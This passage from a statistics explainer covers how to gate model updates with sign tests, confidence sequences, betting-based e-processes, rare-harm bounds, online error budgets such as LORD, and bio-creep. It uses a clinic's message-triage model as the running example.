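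The 95% confidence level also depends on every assumption behind the formula. Greenland and colleagues emphasize that these include assumptions about how the analysis was conducted, for example that nobody chose which result to report after seeing several. A larger n will not correct for a sample that left out the unflagged messages, since it only moves the bound closer to the wrong number.

### Comparing two models on the same messages

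The candidate and the current model labelled the same 2,000 messages, so the clinic can compare them message by message:

| | Current model right | Current model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate right** | 1,770 | 70 |
| **Candidate wrong** | 50 | 110 |

If the two models were equally accurate, each of the 120 messages that only one of them got right would be equally likely to favor either model. The *sign test* therefore treats these messages as tosses of a fair coin. The probability of 70 or more heads in 120 tosses is about 0.04, which is below 0.05, so the clinic can conclude that the candidate is more accurate. The calculation doesn't use the other 1,880 messages.

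Wu and colleagues used this test while training an image classifier, with 25,000 random draws for each comparison. The first candidate was right where the current model was wrong on 3,941 draws, and the reverse happened on 954, so the candidate replaced the current model. For the next candidate, the counts were 401 and 405, and it failed the test.

Pairing helps because some messages are hard for any model. The 110 messages that both models got wrong raise both error rates, but they cancel out in the difference. If the clinic had tested each model on a separate set of 2,000 messages and found the same error rates, the standard error of the difference would have been 0.88 percentage points instead of 0.55, and p would have been about 0.13. The clinic would have needed roughly 2.6 times as many messages per model to match the paired standard error. The benefit depends on how much the models'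 mistakes overlap, and they usually do overlap when the candidate is a retrained version of the current model.

The sign test does not measure the level of risk. Suppose both models had gotten 400 more messages wrong, all of them messages that both had gotten right. The counts of 70 and 50 and the p-value would not change, but the candidate's error rate would be 28%, and the absolute bound would reject it.

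The plain sign test is also stricter than the clinic's relative limit, because it requires an improvement. A candidate exactly as good as the current model has at most a 5% chance of passing. To allow a candidate to be up to one point worse, the clinic needs an upper bound on the difference in risk. Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound because the difference on one message can be −1, 0 or 1. This range is twice as wide as before, so the allowance doubles to 5.5 points, and the bound for a candidate that did one point better is 4.5 points. An empirical Bernstein bound is tighter because the difference is zero on 1,880 messages, but at 1.3 points it is still slightly above the one-point margin.

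### Why repeated looks break a fixed-sample bound

A clinic might compute the exact bound after 1,000 messages, approve the candidate if it passes, and otherwise continue to 2,000 and compute it again. A candidate whose true error rate is exactly 11% has about a 5% chance of passing at each look. Its chance of passing at least once is about 8%, rather than 10%, because some samples would pass both times.

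Every further look adds to this. If the clinic kept collecting messages and checking indefinitely, the bad candidate would be certain to pass eventually. The running average approaches the true rate but keeps fluctuating around it, and the largest fluctuations shrink slightly more slowly than the allowance in a fixed-sample formula. Wu and colleagues warn against a more innocent version of the same mistake, enlarging the sample because the first test failed.

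The damage from extra looks depends on how much slack the bound has. At an error rate of 11%, Hoeffding's allowance equals almost four standard errors, so a bad candidate's chance of approval would stay well below 5% even with several extra looks. The exact bound has almost no slack, so it gives little such protection.

The clinic can divide α among its looks, but only if it fixes the number of looks beforehand. With two looks at 2.5% each, the exact bound after 2,000 messages is 9.3% instead of 9.1%. With ten looks at 0.5% each, it is 9.7%. This method is easy to explain and raises the bound only slightly.

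For an open-ended test, the clinic needs a bound with a stronger guarantee. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) locates the difference in the position of the words "for every n":

*Fixed sample: for every n, P( risk ≤ Uₙ ) ≥ 95%*

*Confidence sequence: P( for every n, risk ≤ Uₙ ) ≥ 95%*

The fixed-sample guarantee allows a different 5% of samples to fail at each n. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines a *confidence sequence* as a series of intervals valid over an unbounded horizon. With a confidence sequence, at most 5% of all possible histories contain a failure at any n.

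### Betting against a bad candidate

To construct such a bound, imagine that the clinic starts with one unit of play money and bets, message by message, that the candidate's risk is below 0.11. For each message let X = 0.11 − loss, which is +0.11 if the candidate is right and −0.89 if it is wrong. The clinic chooses a stake λ before it sees the label and then multiplies its money by 1 + λX. With λ = 0.3, a right answer multiplies the money by 1.033 and a wrong one by 0.733. After n messages the clinic has

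*Eₙ = (1 + λX₁) × (1 + λX₂) × … × (1 + λXₙ)*

If the candidate's risk is exactly 0.11, X averages zero and the game is fair. If the risk is higher, the odds are against the clinic. Either way, the clinic can't expect to end up with more than it started with, however it bets. This makes E an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence against the claim that the candidate is unacceptable.

*Ville's inequality* puts a number on how lucky a gambler can get in such a game. If the money can never go below zero, starts at 1 and cannot be expected to grow, then

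*P( Eₙ ever reaches 1/α ) ≤ α*

A player who starts with one unit in a game that is fair or worse has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20 units. If the chance were higher, a player who stopped at 20 would finish with more than one unit on average, which is impossible in such a game. The clinic can therefore approve the candidate as soon as it holds 20 units, and it may check after every message.

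If errors arrive at a steady 8%, the clinic reaches the threshold at about the 600th message, with 552 right answers and 48 wrong ones (1.033⁵⁵² × 0.733⁴⁸ ≈ 20.3). By the 2,000th message it would have about 23,000 units. At the same error rate, an exact binomial test with a sample size fixed in advance could have passed with about 325 messages. The clinic needs nearly twice as many here because it doesn't fix the sample size in advance.

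The size of the stake determines whether the money grows and how fast. At a true error rate of 10%, which is acceptable, a stake of 0.3 is too large, and the money typically shrinks. With a stake of 0.1 the money would grow, but it would need about 5,700 messages to reach 20. At an error rate of 8%, it would need about 1,150. Wu and colleagues had this problem in a simulation with a fixed stake of 0.2. For the smaller improvements, the logarithm of the money was not expected to grow, so they caution against attributing the gate's low approval rate only to its strict error budget.

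The clinic can remedy this in two ways. It can divide its starting money among several stakes and add up the results, as Wu and colleagues did with stakes of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in their experiment with a numerical solver. Or it can adjust the stake as it learns from earlier messages, which is how Waudby-Smith and Ramdas get their tightest bounds. Both keep the guarantee because the stake never depends on the next label, whereas picking the best stake after seeing the labels would break it.

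The same game works for the paired comparison with a margin. Let X be 0.01 minus the difference in loss between the candidate and the current model. With λ = 0.3, the clinic's 2,000 messages produce about 690 units, easily enough to show that the candidate is not more than one point worse, which the Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds both failed to show. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) uses a paired test of this type, with a tolerated loss, for agents that revise their own prompts and tools. The test accepts a revision as soon as the evidence crosses 1/α.

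Without the margin, the bet does worse than the sign test. The sign test gave p = 0.04 for 70 wins and 50 losses, but even the best fixed stake chosen with hindsight turns them into only 5.3 units, far short of 20. The clinic would need about 3,600 messages at the same rates to show an improvement this way. If it can commit to a sample size, the sign test is the better choice.

### From a bet to a bound, and what it costs

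So far the bet gives only a yes or no for one limit. To get an upper bound, the clinic plays the same game for every possible value m of the risk at once, with X = m − loss. It can rule out each m for which it has reached 20 units. The lowest value ruled out is the upper bound, and the remaining values form the confidence sequence. The game for the true risk is fair, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the clinic ever reaches 20 units in it and wrongly rules out the true risk is at most 5%. The clinic may therefore stop whenever it likes and use the latest bound or even the lowest one so far.

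With the stake of 0.3, the bound after 2,000 messages is 9.8%:

| Method | Upper bound on the candidate's risk | Suitable losses | Permitted looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 10.7% | Any between 0 and 1 | One |
| Empirical Bernstein | 10.1% | Any between 0 and 1, best with low variance | One |
| Exact binomial | 9.1% | Right or wrong | One |
| Exact binomial, α split ten ways | 9.7% | Right or wrong | Ten, planned |
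| Betting with λ = 0.3 | 9.8% | Any between 0 and 1 | Unlimited |

The bet gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality here, even though the bet's guarantee is stronger, because it uses the low variance of the losses. This advantage depends on the clinic having had a good idea of the error rate when it set the stake.

Comparing two versions of Hoeffding's bound shows how much unlimited looks widen the allowance. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that Hoeffding's inequality itself comes from a game of this type with the stake tuned to a planned sample size. The sequence of bounds from that game is valid at all times, and at the planned size it equals Hoeffding's bound exactly. At any other size, the allowance is wider than that of an ordinary Hoeffding bound for the same number of messages, by 25% at a quarter of the planned size or at four times the planned size. If the clinic continues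 much longer, the allowance stops shrinking.

The stakes have to get smaller over time for the allowance to shrink to zero. With the default stakes that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest for this Hoeffding-type sequence, the allowance shrinks roughly like √(ln n / n), compared with √(1/n) for a fixed sample. A one-sided version of the sequence adds about 4.3 points after 2,000 messages, compared with 2.7 for the fixed-sample formula. The bound would then be 12.3%, and the clinic would reject its candidate. A deployer who can roughly predict when the decision will be made should tune the sequence to that point.

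*Asymptotic* confidence sequences are the counterpart of intervals based on the bell curve. They are approximations that become accurate as the sample grows, so they cannot support a guarantee of at most 5% that holds from the first message on.

All these sequences assume that the risk being estimated stays constant. Under drift, a deployed model's risk changes over time, so Lamaakal and colleagues' controller uses only a recent window of cases. The cases must also be new to the candidate, because testing many versions on the same cases can let later versions fit them.

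### Rare harms

An average error rate of 8% can conceal a small number of much worse mistakes. Suppose the clinic wants at most one message in 10,000 to be a heart attack that the model marks as routine. If the true rate of such mistakes is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The exact 95% upper bound is the p that makes this chance 5%:

*U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from ln(20), which is 2.996. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the clinic needs about 30,000 cases without a single such mistake. Even if its 2,000 messages contained no such mistakes, they would only show that the rate is below 0.15%, fifteen times the limit. Wu and colleagues likewise report an upper limit of 0.19% on the error rate of a gate that made no wrong approval in 2,000 simulated series. This is higher than 0.15% because they use a two-sided interval and a different approximation.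 The two-sided exact interval in *Scoring What Matters* (2026) replaces 0.05 with 0.025 in the formula, which raises the 3 to about 3.7 and the requirement to 37,000 cases.

For the clinic's 8%, all five methods in the table gave a bound below the limit. When harms are rare, the choice of formula determines whether a test is feasible. After 30,000 clean cases, Hoeffding's inequality still gives a bound of 0.7%. Reaching a bound of 1 in 10,000 would take about 150 million cases with Hoeffding's inequality and about 86,000 with the empirical Bernstein bound.

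Even a good model can easily fail to complete 30,000 cases without an event. If the true event rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, the chance of seeing no events is 22%. At 1 in 100,000, it is 74%. The clinic can instead plan to allow one event, which raises the requirement to about 47,000 cases.

A bet can handle this too, but the stake determines how much the clinic loses at the first event. With the largest possible stake, the clinic reaches 20 units after the same 30,000 clean cases, but a single event takes all its money and it can never recover. With a stake of 0.5, it needs 60,000 clean cases, but an event takes only half its money, which it can win back with about 14,000 more clean cases.

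It is easy to generate 30,000 outputs when testing a language model, but they are often not 30,000 independent cases. *Scoring What Matters* distinguishes between the failure rate for a single prompt, for a fixed bank of 32 prompts and for a whole population of prompts. A developer who draws 1,000 answers to each of 30 prompts can measure the rates for those prompts well but still learns little about how the model will handle the next user's prompt. Users may also deliberately try to cause failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that such attacks can make catastrophic outputs far more common than in ordinary use, and that improbable events eventually become certain when a model is used at large scale. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that sends a million answers a day produces about a hundred failures daily.

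Several groups are trying to estimate such rates from fewer samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If an output has a 1 in 10 chance of passing each of four successive thresholds, given that it passed the one before, its chance of passing all four is 1 in 10,000, but the evaluator can estimate each step from a modest sample. The method estimates only the probability that a model ranks one particular word or word fragment highest.

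In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate risk over whole answers. The model writes several answers in parallel, and their method periodically shifts computation toward the unfinished ones that seem, from the model's internal activity, to be heading for the harmful event. It weights the answers so that this shift doesn't inflate the final estimate. On safety-related tasks with small and large models, the method was more efficient and more reliable than plain sampling.

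An efficient estimate of risk can justify rejecting a candidate early, because the harmful answers found in computing it are real outputs of the model. Approval requires an upper bound, which limits how far the estimate could fall below the true rate and covers the prompts as well as the sampling of answers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite problem, the difficulty of proving that a model is unsafe with exact binomial intervals. When a test finds no harmful output, the lower end of the interval is zero, so plain sampling gives little help if failures are rare.

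The 3/n rule covers only the harm that the evaluators were looking for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instead bounds the probability that the next case will show a kind of failure that testing has not yet revealed. This probability changes during testing because each kind of failure stops counting toward it once discovered, so the method starts a new e-process at every step and combines them. To check the bound against the true probability, the paper treats 4,961 SWE-Chat sessions as the entire population and draws 3,000 of them at random, repeating this 1,000 times. The bound depends on a fixed list of failure types. If the list has a single entry for "wrong answer", then after the first wrong answer, no later one counts as a new kind of failure, including the missed heart attack.

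## Sharing the permitted error among releases

The clinic's candidate made 160 errors in 2,000 messages. Its Hoeffding bound was 10.7%, below the 11% limit, so it passed. That calculation allowed a 5% chance of a bad approval for this release alone. If the clinic expects ten releases and wants the total chance of a bad approval to stay within 5%, it can allow each release 0.5% (α = 0.005). The bound then rises to 11.6% and the candidate fails. At the same observed error rate, it would need 2,944 messages to pass. The exact binomial bound at α = 0.005 is 9.7%, so a clinic that had chosen that formula beforehand could still approve the candidate.

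The clinic can divide the permitted error equally among releases or in other ways, and the right division depends on what it wants to guarantee about the series of releases.

### What "cumulative error" can mean

Suppose the clinic receives twenty candidates that alternate between good (a true error rate of 8%) and bad (12%), starting with a good one. The gate approves every good candidate and has an independent 5% chance of approving each bad one. An approved bad model stays in service until the next candidate replaces it.

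Let Vₖ be 1 if the gate approves candidate k and the candidate is bad, and 0 otherwise. Let Rₖ be 1 if the gate approves candidate k, good or bad, and 0 otherwise. Let rₜ be the true risk of the model in service in period t. The table caps each kind of error at 5% and average risk at the usual 11%.

| Guarantee | Formula | Value in this series | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate per release | P(approve candidate k, if it is bad) ≤ 5%, for each k | 5% | Yes |
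| Family-wise error rate | P(V₁ + V₂ + … ≥ 1) ≤ 5% | 40% | No |
| Expected bad approvals in a moving window of four releases | E[Vₖ₋₃ + … + Vₖ] ≤ 0.05, for each k | 0.10 | No |
| Expected share of bad approvals | E[(V₁ + … + Vₖ) / max(R₁ + … + Rₖ, 1)] ≤ 5% | 4.4% | Yes |
| Average risk of the deployed model | (r₁ + … + r_T) / T ≤ 11% | 8.1% on average | Yes |

The same gate therefore satisfies three of these guarantees and violates two. Feng and colleagues based their approval policies on the moving window, Gao and colleagues limit the expected share, which they call the "false evolution rate", and Feng's 2020 method limits the average risk.

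The expected number of bad approvals over the whole series is 0.5, which is higher than the 40% chance of having any (the family-wise error rate) because some series contain two or more. The expected share of approvals that are bad is lower than both, because one bad approval among eleven counts as only 9%. This order always holds, so a cap on the expected number also caps the family-wise error rate, and a cap on the family-wise error rate also caps the expected share. If every candidate is bad, the share is 100% whenever the gate approves anything, so its expected value equals the family-wise error rate. Limiting the share is therefore more lenient than limiting the family-wise error rate only for developers who submit some good candidates.

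Average risk doesn't fit into this order, because an unchanged model's risk can exceed 11% when the population changes, even if the gate makes no bad approvals.

The expected share can also be misleading when there are few releases. In the invented series, the actual share is zero about 60% of the time and at least 9% otherwise. For short series or strongly correlated tests, *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) recommends a stricter guarantee that limits the probability that the share ever exceeds a chosen threshold.

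Xu and Ramdas (2020) point out in *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* that most earlier guarantees on the expected share hold only at a time fixed in advance, so they don't cover a developer who uses the results to decide when to end the series. The guarantee for their algorithm, SupLORD, covers this case.

### Why the shares add up

Under the family-wise guarantee, the chance of any bad approval is at most the budget. This holds if the k-th test approves a bad candidate with probability at most αₖ, whatever happened before it, and the levels α₁, α₂, … sum to at most the budget in every possible history. Wu and colleagues prove this for systems that modify themselves, using a standard three-step argument.

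1. *One release, with its past fixed.* Just before the clinic opens test k, it has all the earlier results, a frozen candidate and a level αₖ. The candidate is either good or bad, although nobody knows which. If it is good, this test can't produce a bad approval. If it is bad, the gate approves it with probability at most αₖ. In both cases, *P(Vₖ = 1, given the past) ≤ αₖ*.

2. *One release, over all possible pasts.* The overall probability of a bad approval at test k is the average of these conditional probabilities. Therefore *P(Vₖ = 1) ≤ E[αₖ]*.

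3. *All releases together.* The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is the *union bound*. Therefore *P(at least one bad approval) ≤ E[α₁ + α₂ + …] ≤ budget*.

The developer can study every earlier result before building the next candidate, because the first step holds separately for each possible set of earlier results. The clinic can also use those results to choose αₖ, as long as it chooses before test k begins and the total stays within the budget. The tests don't have to be independent, since the union bound holds for any events.

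The first step makes the demanding assumption that the test keeps its error rate given everything the developer has learned. A fresh random sample of messages ensures this. Reusing the old 2,000 messages can violate the assumption, and dividing the budget more finely doesn't fix that.

The sum includes every test the clinic starts, so failed attempts also use up some of the permitted error. If the clinic rejects nine candidates, it must test the next one at the tenth level, even though it has not updated its model. Interrupted tests count too, because otherwise a developer could start a test, look at the first hundred labels, abandon it if they were unfavorable and try again without using any more of the permitted error. Wu and colleagues' protocol reserves the level in a permanent record before anyone sees a result, and restarting the software must not reset the count. In their image-classifier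 experiment, the two tests, at 2.5% and 0.83%, together used 3.3 of the 5 percentage points permitted, although only the first candidate passed.

### Equal shares or an open series

Dividing the permitted error equally requires knowing the maximum number of tests in advance, as *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) notes for medical trials that keep adding new treatments. If a clinic divides all of its permitted error among ten releases, it has none left for an eleventh.

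For a series with no planned end, the levels must shrink quickly enough that their sum stays finite. One simple choice is

*αₖ = budget / [k(k + 1)]*

Each term 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so when the clinic adds the first K terms, everything cancels except 1 − 1/(K + 1). This is the fraction of the budget it has used after K tests. After ten tests it has used ten elevenths, and it can never use the whole budget.

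The table compares the two schedules for a 5% budget. It also shows how many messages a candidate with an observed error rate of 8% needs to pass the 11% limit under Hoeffding's inequality.

| Attempt | Level, ten equal shares | Messages needed | Level, open series | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2,944 | 2.5% | 2,050 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 2,944 | 0.83% | 2,660 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 2,944 | 0.42% | 3,045 |
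| 10 | 0.5% | 2,944 | 0.045% | 4,276 |
| 20 | none left | – | 0.012% | 5,020 |

The open series gives larger levels to the first two attempts and smaller ones from the third on. With 2,000 messages, the clinic's candidate would narrowly fail even as the first attempt. A deployer who knows the number of releases but expects the early ones to matter most can make the level for release k proportional to 1/k. For ten releases, this gives 1.7% to the first and 0.17% to the last. Wu and colleagues treat equal shares as the transparent default for a known number of tests and find no schedule that gives the best chance of approval in general.

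Starting a new error budget every January can be reasonable if the clinic describes the guarantee as 5% per year. The clinic can no longer claim 5% for the life of the product, because over ten years the union bound allows a chance of up to 50% of at least one bad approval.

### What a late attempt costs

Passing at the observed error rate is only part of the cost. The clinic also wants a good candidate to have a high chance of passing, which statisticians call *power*. For the paired comparison, let g be the candidate's true gain over the current model and β the acceptable chance of missing it. If the clinic fixes the sample size in advance and uses Hoeffding's inequality, Wu and colleagues show that it is enough to have

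*n > (2 / g²) × ( √ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β) )²*

For a true gain of 0.02, 80% power (β = 0.2) and a 5% budget on the open schedule, the first attempt needs about 51,000 messages and the tenth about 82,000. A single test at the full 5% would need about 45,000. The clinic receives 1,000 messages a day, so the tenth attempt would require labeling every message for almost twelve weeks.

These sample sizes are sufficient for this test, but a more powerful test can require far fewer messages. The clinic's two models disagree on only 6% of messages. If a candidate with a gain of 0.02 had the same disagreement rate, the sign test would need roughly 1,200 messages at the first attempt and 2,600 at the tenth. The tenth attempt would still need more than twice as many messages as the first, but using a test that accounts for how often the models agree reduces the sample size much more than a better schedule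 could.

Many teams have a fixed number of labels for each release, so testing at a smaller α reduces their power to detect a real gain. Wu and colleagues calculated this loss for a simple case in which each comparison comes out as +1 or −1, the true gain is 0.10 and the test can use at most 512 comparisons. Their betting test detects the gain 28.7% of the time at α = 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the tenth level of the open schedule. The low power is partly due to their test, but no test could detect the gain more than 14.6% of the time at that level.

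If the evidence per release never grows, approvals eventually stop. Suppose no possible test result is more than 1,000 times as likely for a good candidate as for an unacceptable one. A good candidate's chance of passing is then at most 1,000 × αₖ. The levels sum to at most 5%, so the expected number of approvals over an infinite series is at most 50. Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The clinic can avoid this limit by slowly enlarging its samples as the series goes on. The hundredth attempt would need about 113,000 messages, a little over twice as many as the first.

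### Recovering the share of a good candidate

The union bound is often too cautious. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, attribute this to two kinds of candidates. Very bad candidates seldom pass, so they use little of their share of the permitted error, and good ones use none because approving them is not an error.

A gate can recover some of this by passing the level of each approved candidate on to the next. With ten equal shares, the clinic tests the first candidate at 0.5%. If it approves that candidate, it tests the second at 1.0%, and after another approval it tests the third at 1.5%. After a rejection, it tests the next candidate at 0.5% again. This preserves the family-wise guarantee, which limits the probability of at least one bad approval in the series. If the approved candidate was good, approving it was not an error, so the clinic can reuse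 its share. If it was bad, the series already contains a bad approval, and a second one doesn't count as a further error under the guarantee.

*The Online Closure Principle* (2022) describes an extreme version that tests each candidate at the full 5% until one fails, which ends the series. The gate can make a bad approval only if it approves the first bad candidate it tests, and the chance of that is at most 5%. But an unlucky sample can also lead the gate to reject a good candidate and end all updates, so a deployer would have to be very confident in the early candidates.

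Passing on levels works even when the tests aren't independent. However, Tian and Ramdas found in simulations that it barely improved power unless the good candidates were clustered at the beginning. When good and bad candidates are mixed, the gate often wastes its extra budget on a bad one. Their more powerful method, ADDIS-Spending, adjusts to the apparent number of good candidates and to how far the bad ones fall short. It assumes that each test is independent of the others, or depends only on those close to it in time. That assumption is hard to defend when a developer builds each candidate on the results of the last.

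### Earning budget through approvals

A deployer who limits the share of bad approvals can gain much more permitted error. A 5% limit allows one bad update among 20 approvals and two among 40, so each approval justifies some additional risk. Foster and Stine introduced this idea in 2008 as *alpha-investing*. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) describes their rule, in which a failed test subtracts slightly more than its level from the permitted error and a successful one adds at most α.

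A later rule, LORD, is easier to follow. Xu and Ramdas compare its balance with that of ordinary spending:

*Spending: balance = α − (α₁ + … + αₖ)*

*LORD: balance = α × max(approvals, 1) − (α₁ + … + αₖ)*

A spending balance can only fall. Under LORD, each approval after the first adds α. The first adds nothing because the starting balance already covers it. In this example with α = 5%, the clinic may choose any level up to its current balance:

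| Release | Level | Decision | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | Approve | 3% |
| 2 | 2% | Approve | 6% |
| 3 | 3% | Reject | 3% |
| 4 | 1.5% | Approve | 6.5% |
| 5 | 3% | Approve | 8.5% |

The levels already add up to 11.5%, more than twice what a family-wise budget would allow, and the clinic could test its sixth candidate at 8.5%.

The first two steps of the earlier proof explain what this achieves. The expected number of bad approvals is at most the expected sum of the levels, and LORD keeps that sum within 5% of the number of approvals, counting at least one. It follows that

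*E[bad approvals] / E[max(approvals, 1)] ≤ 5%*

This is a ratio of two averages, which differs slightly from the expected share in the table of guarantees. Robertson and colleagues report that the two are very similar in some settings but not in general. To limit the expected share itself, LORD also requires that the tests be independent and that an extra approval never lower later levels. SupLORD requires neither condition. Independence is hard to satisfy when agents build on past feedback, so Gao and colleagues use e-processes to avoid assuming it.

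In a simulation of 1,000 tests, Robertson and colleagues found that ordinary spending detected fewer than 20% of the real effects, however common these were. LORD detected substantially more unless real effects were very rare. Another rule, SAFFRON, is designed to avoid spending budget on candidates with little chance of passing. When more than 70% of the effects were real, it detected more of them than uncorrected testing at 5%, because its earned levels can exceed 5%. All these rules kept the expected share of false findings below 5%. With uncorrected testing, that share reached 65% when only 1% of the effects were real. A release gate runs far fewer tests than this, so it has less time both to earn budget and to exhaust it.

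The drawback is that the procedure allows some bad approvals. After 40 approvals, the clinic should expect up to two to be bad, and it cannot tell from the procedure which ones they are.

### When the balance runs out or grows too large

*Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (Ramdas, Yang and colleagues, 2017) uses the term *alpha-death* for the state in which decision-making ends permanently because the balance is practically zero. Every spending schedule moves toward this state if sample sizes stay the same. Alpha-investing postpones it, but a long run of bad candidates can still use up the balance, and then only an exceptionally strong candidate can pass. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) calls alpha-death the biggest practical problem in anomaly detection, where real anomalies are rare and the algorithm seldom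 adds to its balance.

A large balance of permitted error creates a danger that Ramdas and colleagues call *piggybacking*. Suppose the clinic approves 40 good updates and then changes supplier, and the new supplier's candidates are mostly bad. The large balance lets the clinic test them at very lenient levels, so it may approve several bad ones in a row. The 40 earlier successes keep the share of bad updates among those approved low over the whole series, but the clinic now treats patients using the recent models, which may be bad.

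As a remedy, Ramdas and colleagues let old approvals count for less. With a discount of 0.9 per release, an approval ten releases ago has a weight of 0.35. The balance earned from it shrinks too, which limits piggybacking. The discount also lets the clinic recover from alpha-death. If it stops testing for a while, past approvals lose their weight, and it can eventually start again with a fresh balance. However, the discounted guarantee covers mainly recent approvals, so the clinic can no longer make a claim about the share of wrong approvals over the whole life of the product.

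Earned budget also creates an incentive to submit easy candidates. *Cost-aware Generalized α-investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) cites earlier concerns that researchers could first run tests they are sure to pass, to build up budget for more doubtful ones. A software developer could do this by proposing many trivial changes. Feng and colleagues therefore reward only versions that prove better than the previous benchmark.

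### Whether a strict budget is worth its cost

In Wu and colleagues' simulations with artificial data, a gate that tested every candidate at 5% made at least one bad approval in 3.35% to 3.95% of series of 40 rounds. A family-wise budget cut this to between 0.15% and 0.20%. But almost all the mistakes it prevented were approvals of candidates that made no difference, which counted as bad because the rule required an improvement. The gate with the budget also needed more evidence, approved fewer good updates and ended with lower performance. A rule with a small margin would have accepted those harmless candidates without counting them as errors, and the budget would have prevented only real losses.

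In experiments on a numerical solver, adopting every candidate that looked better on eight trial tasks led to at least one bad approval in 76.5% of series. When each promising candidate also had to pass a proper test at the 5% level, none of 2,000 series had a bad approval, so a family-wise error budget could not have prevented any more. The individual 5% tests did this well because they were cautious in this experiment. In general, they do not guarantee that the chance of a bad approval across a whole series stays below 5%.

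A family-wise budget is therefore most useful when a single bad approval could do serious harm, such as an update that makes the clinic's model miss heart attacks. For frequent changes that staff can easily reverse, limiting the share of approvals that are bad lets more improvements through. Both guarantees count a bad update as one mistake, whether it is slightly bad or disastrous. Ramdas and colleagues partly address this for the share by letting the deployer give important decisions more weight before testing them. The clinic could count a bad change to its chest-pain rules as five mistakes and a bad change to its prescription rules as one.

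## Preventing a slow decline through many small losses

The clinic's relative limit allows a candidate to be up to one percentage point worse than the current model. Suppose the first model errs on 9% of messages and the clinic then approves ten updates, each just under a point worse than the version it replaces. The tenth errs on almost 19%. All ten approvals were correct under the rule, so even an error budget of zero would not have prevented them. *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2008) discusses this danger, called bio-creep, in repeated drug trials.

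The clinic's absolute limit of 11% would have stopped this decline after one or two releases. But if a clinic's first model erred on only 4% of messages, its error rate could rise by almost seven percentage points before the limit blocked an update.

Larger samples make the problem worse because they make it easier for the clinic to confirm that a small loss is within the margin. If two versions disagree on 6% of messages, as the clinic's do, a candidate that is half a percentage point worse passes the relative test about 23% of the time with 2,000 messages and about 89% of the time with 20,000.

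Wrong labels also make bad candidates more likely to be approved. In drug trials, patients who switch treatments make the two groups look more alike. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants cross over to the other group, the chance of claiming non-inferiority can rise from the nominal 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. If a random 10% of the clinic's labels are wrong, the measured difference in error rate is a fifth smaller than the true difference. A candidate that is 1.2 points worse then appears only 0.96 points worse, which is inside the margin.

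Bio-creep may be uncommon among drugs. In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated chains of eleven trials, one against a placebo and ten against an existing drug. Ineffective or harmful drugs rarely gained approval unless the existing drug's effect changed between trials, for example because fewer patients responded to it.

Their simulated trials had safeguards that a software gate may lack. A new drug had to retain half of the existing drug's effect, and most of the simulations compared each new drug with the approved drug that had the highest estimated effect. Their definition of bio-creep was also narrower, since it did not count a drug that lost a third of the original effect. Software is also quicker and easier to change than a drug.

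### How acceptable updates add up to a worse model

A margin makes sense if users get something in return, such as fewer side effects or a lower price. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found no clear benefit of this kind in many comparisons of stents and valves. It warns that bio-creep, a gradual loss of efficacy, can occur when manufacturers test each generation only against the one before.

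Feng and colleagues require an improvement in return for any loss: an *acceptable* update is better on at least one *endpoint*, such as sensitivity, and within the margin on all the others. This rule prevents a developer from submitting a model that is slightly worse at everything. But a developer can still get there in two steps. Suppose the margin is five points for both sensitivity and specificity:

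| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Against the previous version | Against the first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80.00% | 80.00% | – | – |
| Second | 77.50% | 81.25% | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Third | 78.75% | 78.75% | Acceptable | Unacceptable, worse on both |

The second version gains specificity but loses sensitivity, and the third regains some sensitivity but loses more specificity than the second gained. Twenty updates of this kind would lower both endpoints by 12.5 points, even though each would be acceptable when compared with the version before it.

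### Which earlier model to compare with

The two simplest policies are what Feng and colleagues call *Reset*, which compares each candidate with the latest approved model, and *Baseline*, which compares each candidate with the first model. Reset allows the decline shown in the table. Under Baseline, an acceptable candidate can be at most one margin worse than the first model. *A victim of its own progress* recommends a similar fixed reference point for migraine drugs, with margins based at least partly on the comparator's original placebo-controlled trials.

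Baseline doesn't protect improvements made after the first release. If the first model had 70% sensitivity and specificity and the current one has 80% on both, a candidate with 71% on both is still acceptable.

The strictest option compares a candidate with every model approved so far. On each endpoint, the candidate must score within the margin of the best score any of them achieved. If the best sensitivity so far is 84% and the margin is five points, the candidate needs a sensitivity of at least 79%. A new best score raises this floor, and nothing lowers it as long as the population stays the same. The total permitted loss across all releases is therefore one margin, instead of one margin per release.

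This can make later approvals difficult, because a candidate has to come close to both the best sensitivity and the best specificity, which may belong to different models.

### A gate that compares with every approved model

Feng and colleagues based a policy called BAC, for "bad approval count", on this strict comparison. It counts an approval as bad if the new model is unacceptable relative to *any* previously approved model. A slow decline therefore counts as a series of bad approvals, which a budget can limit.

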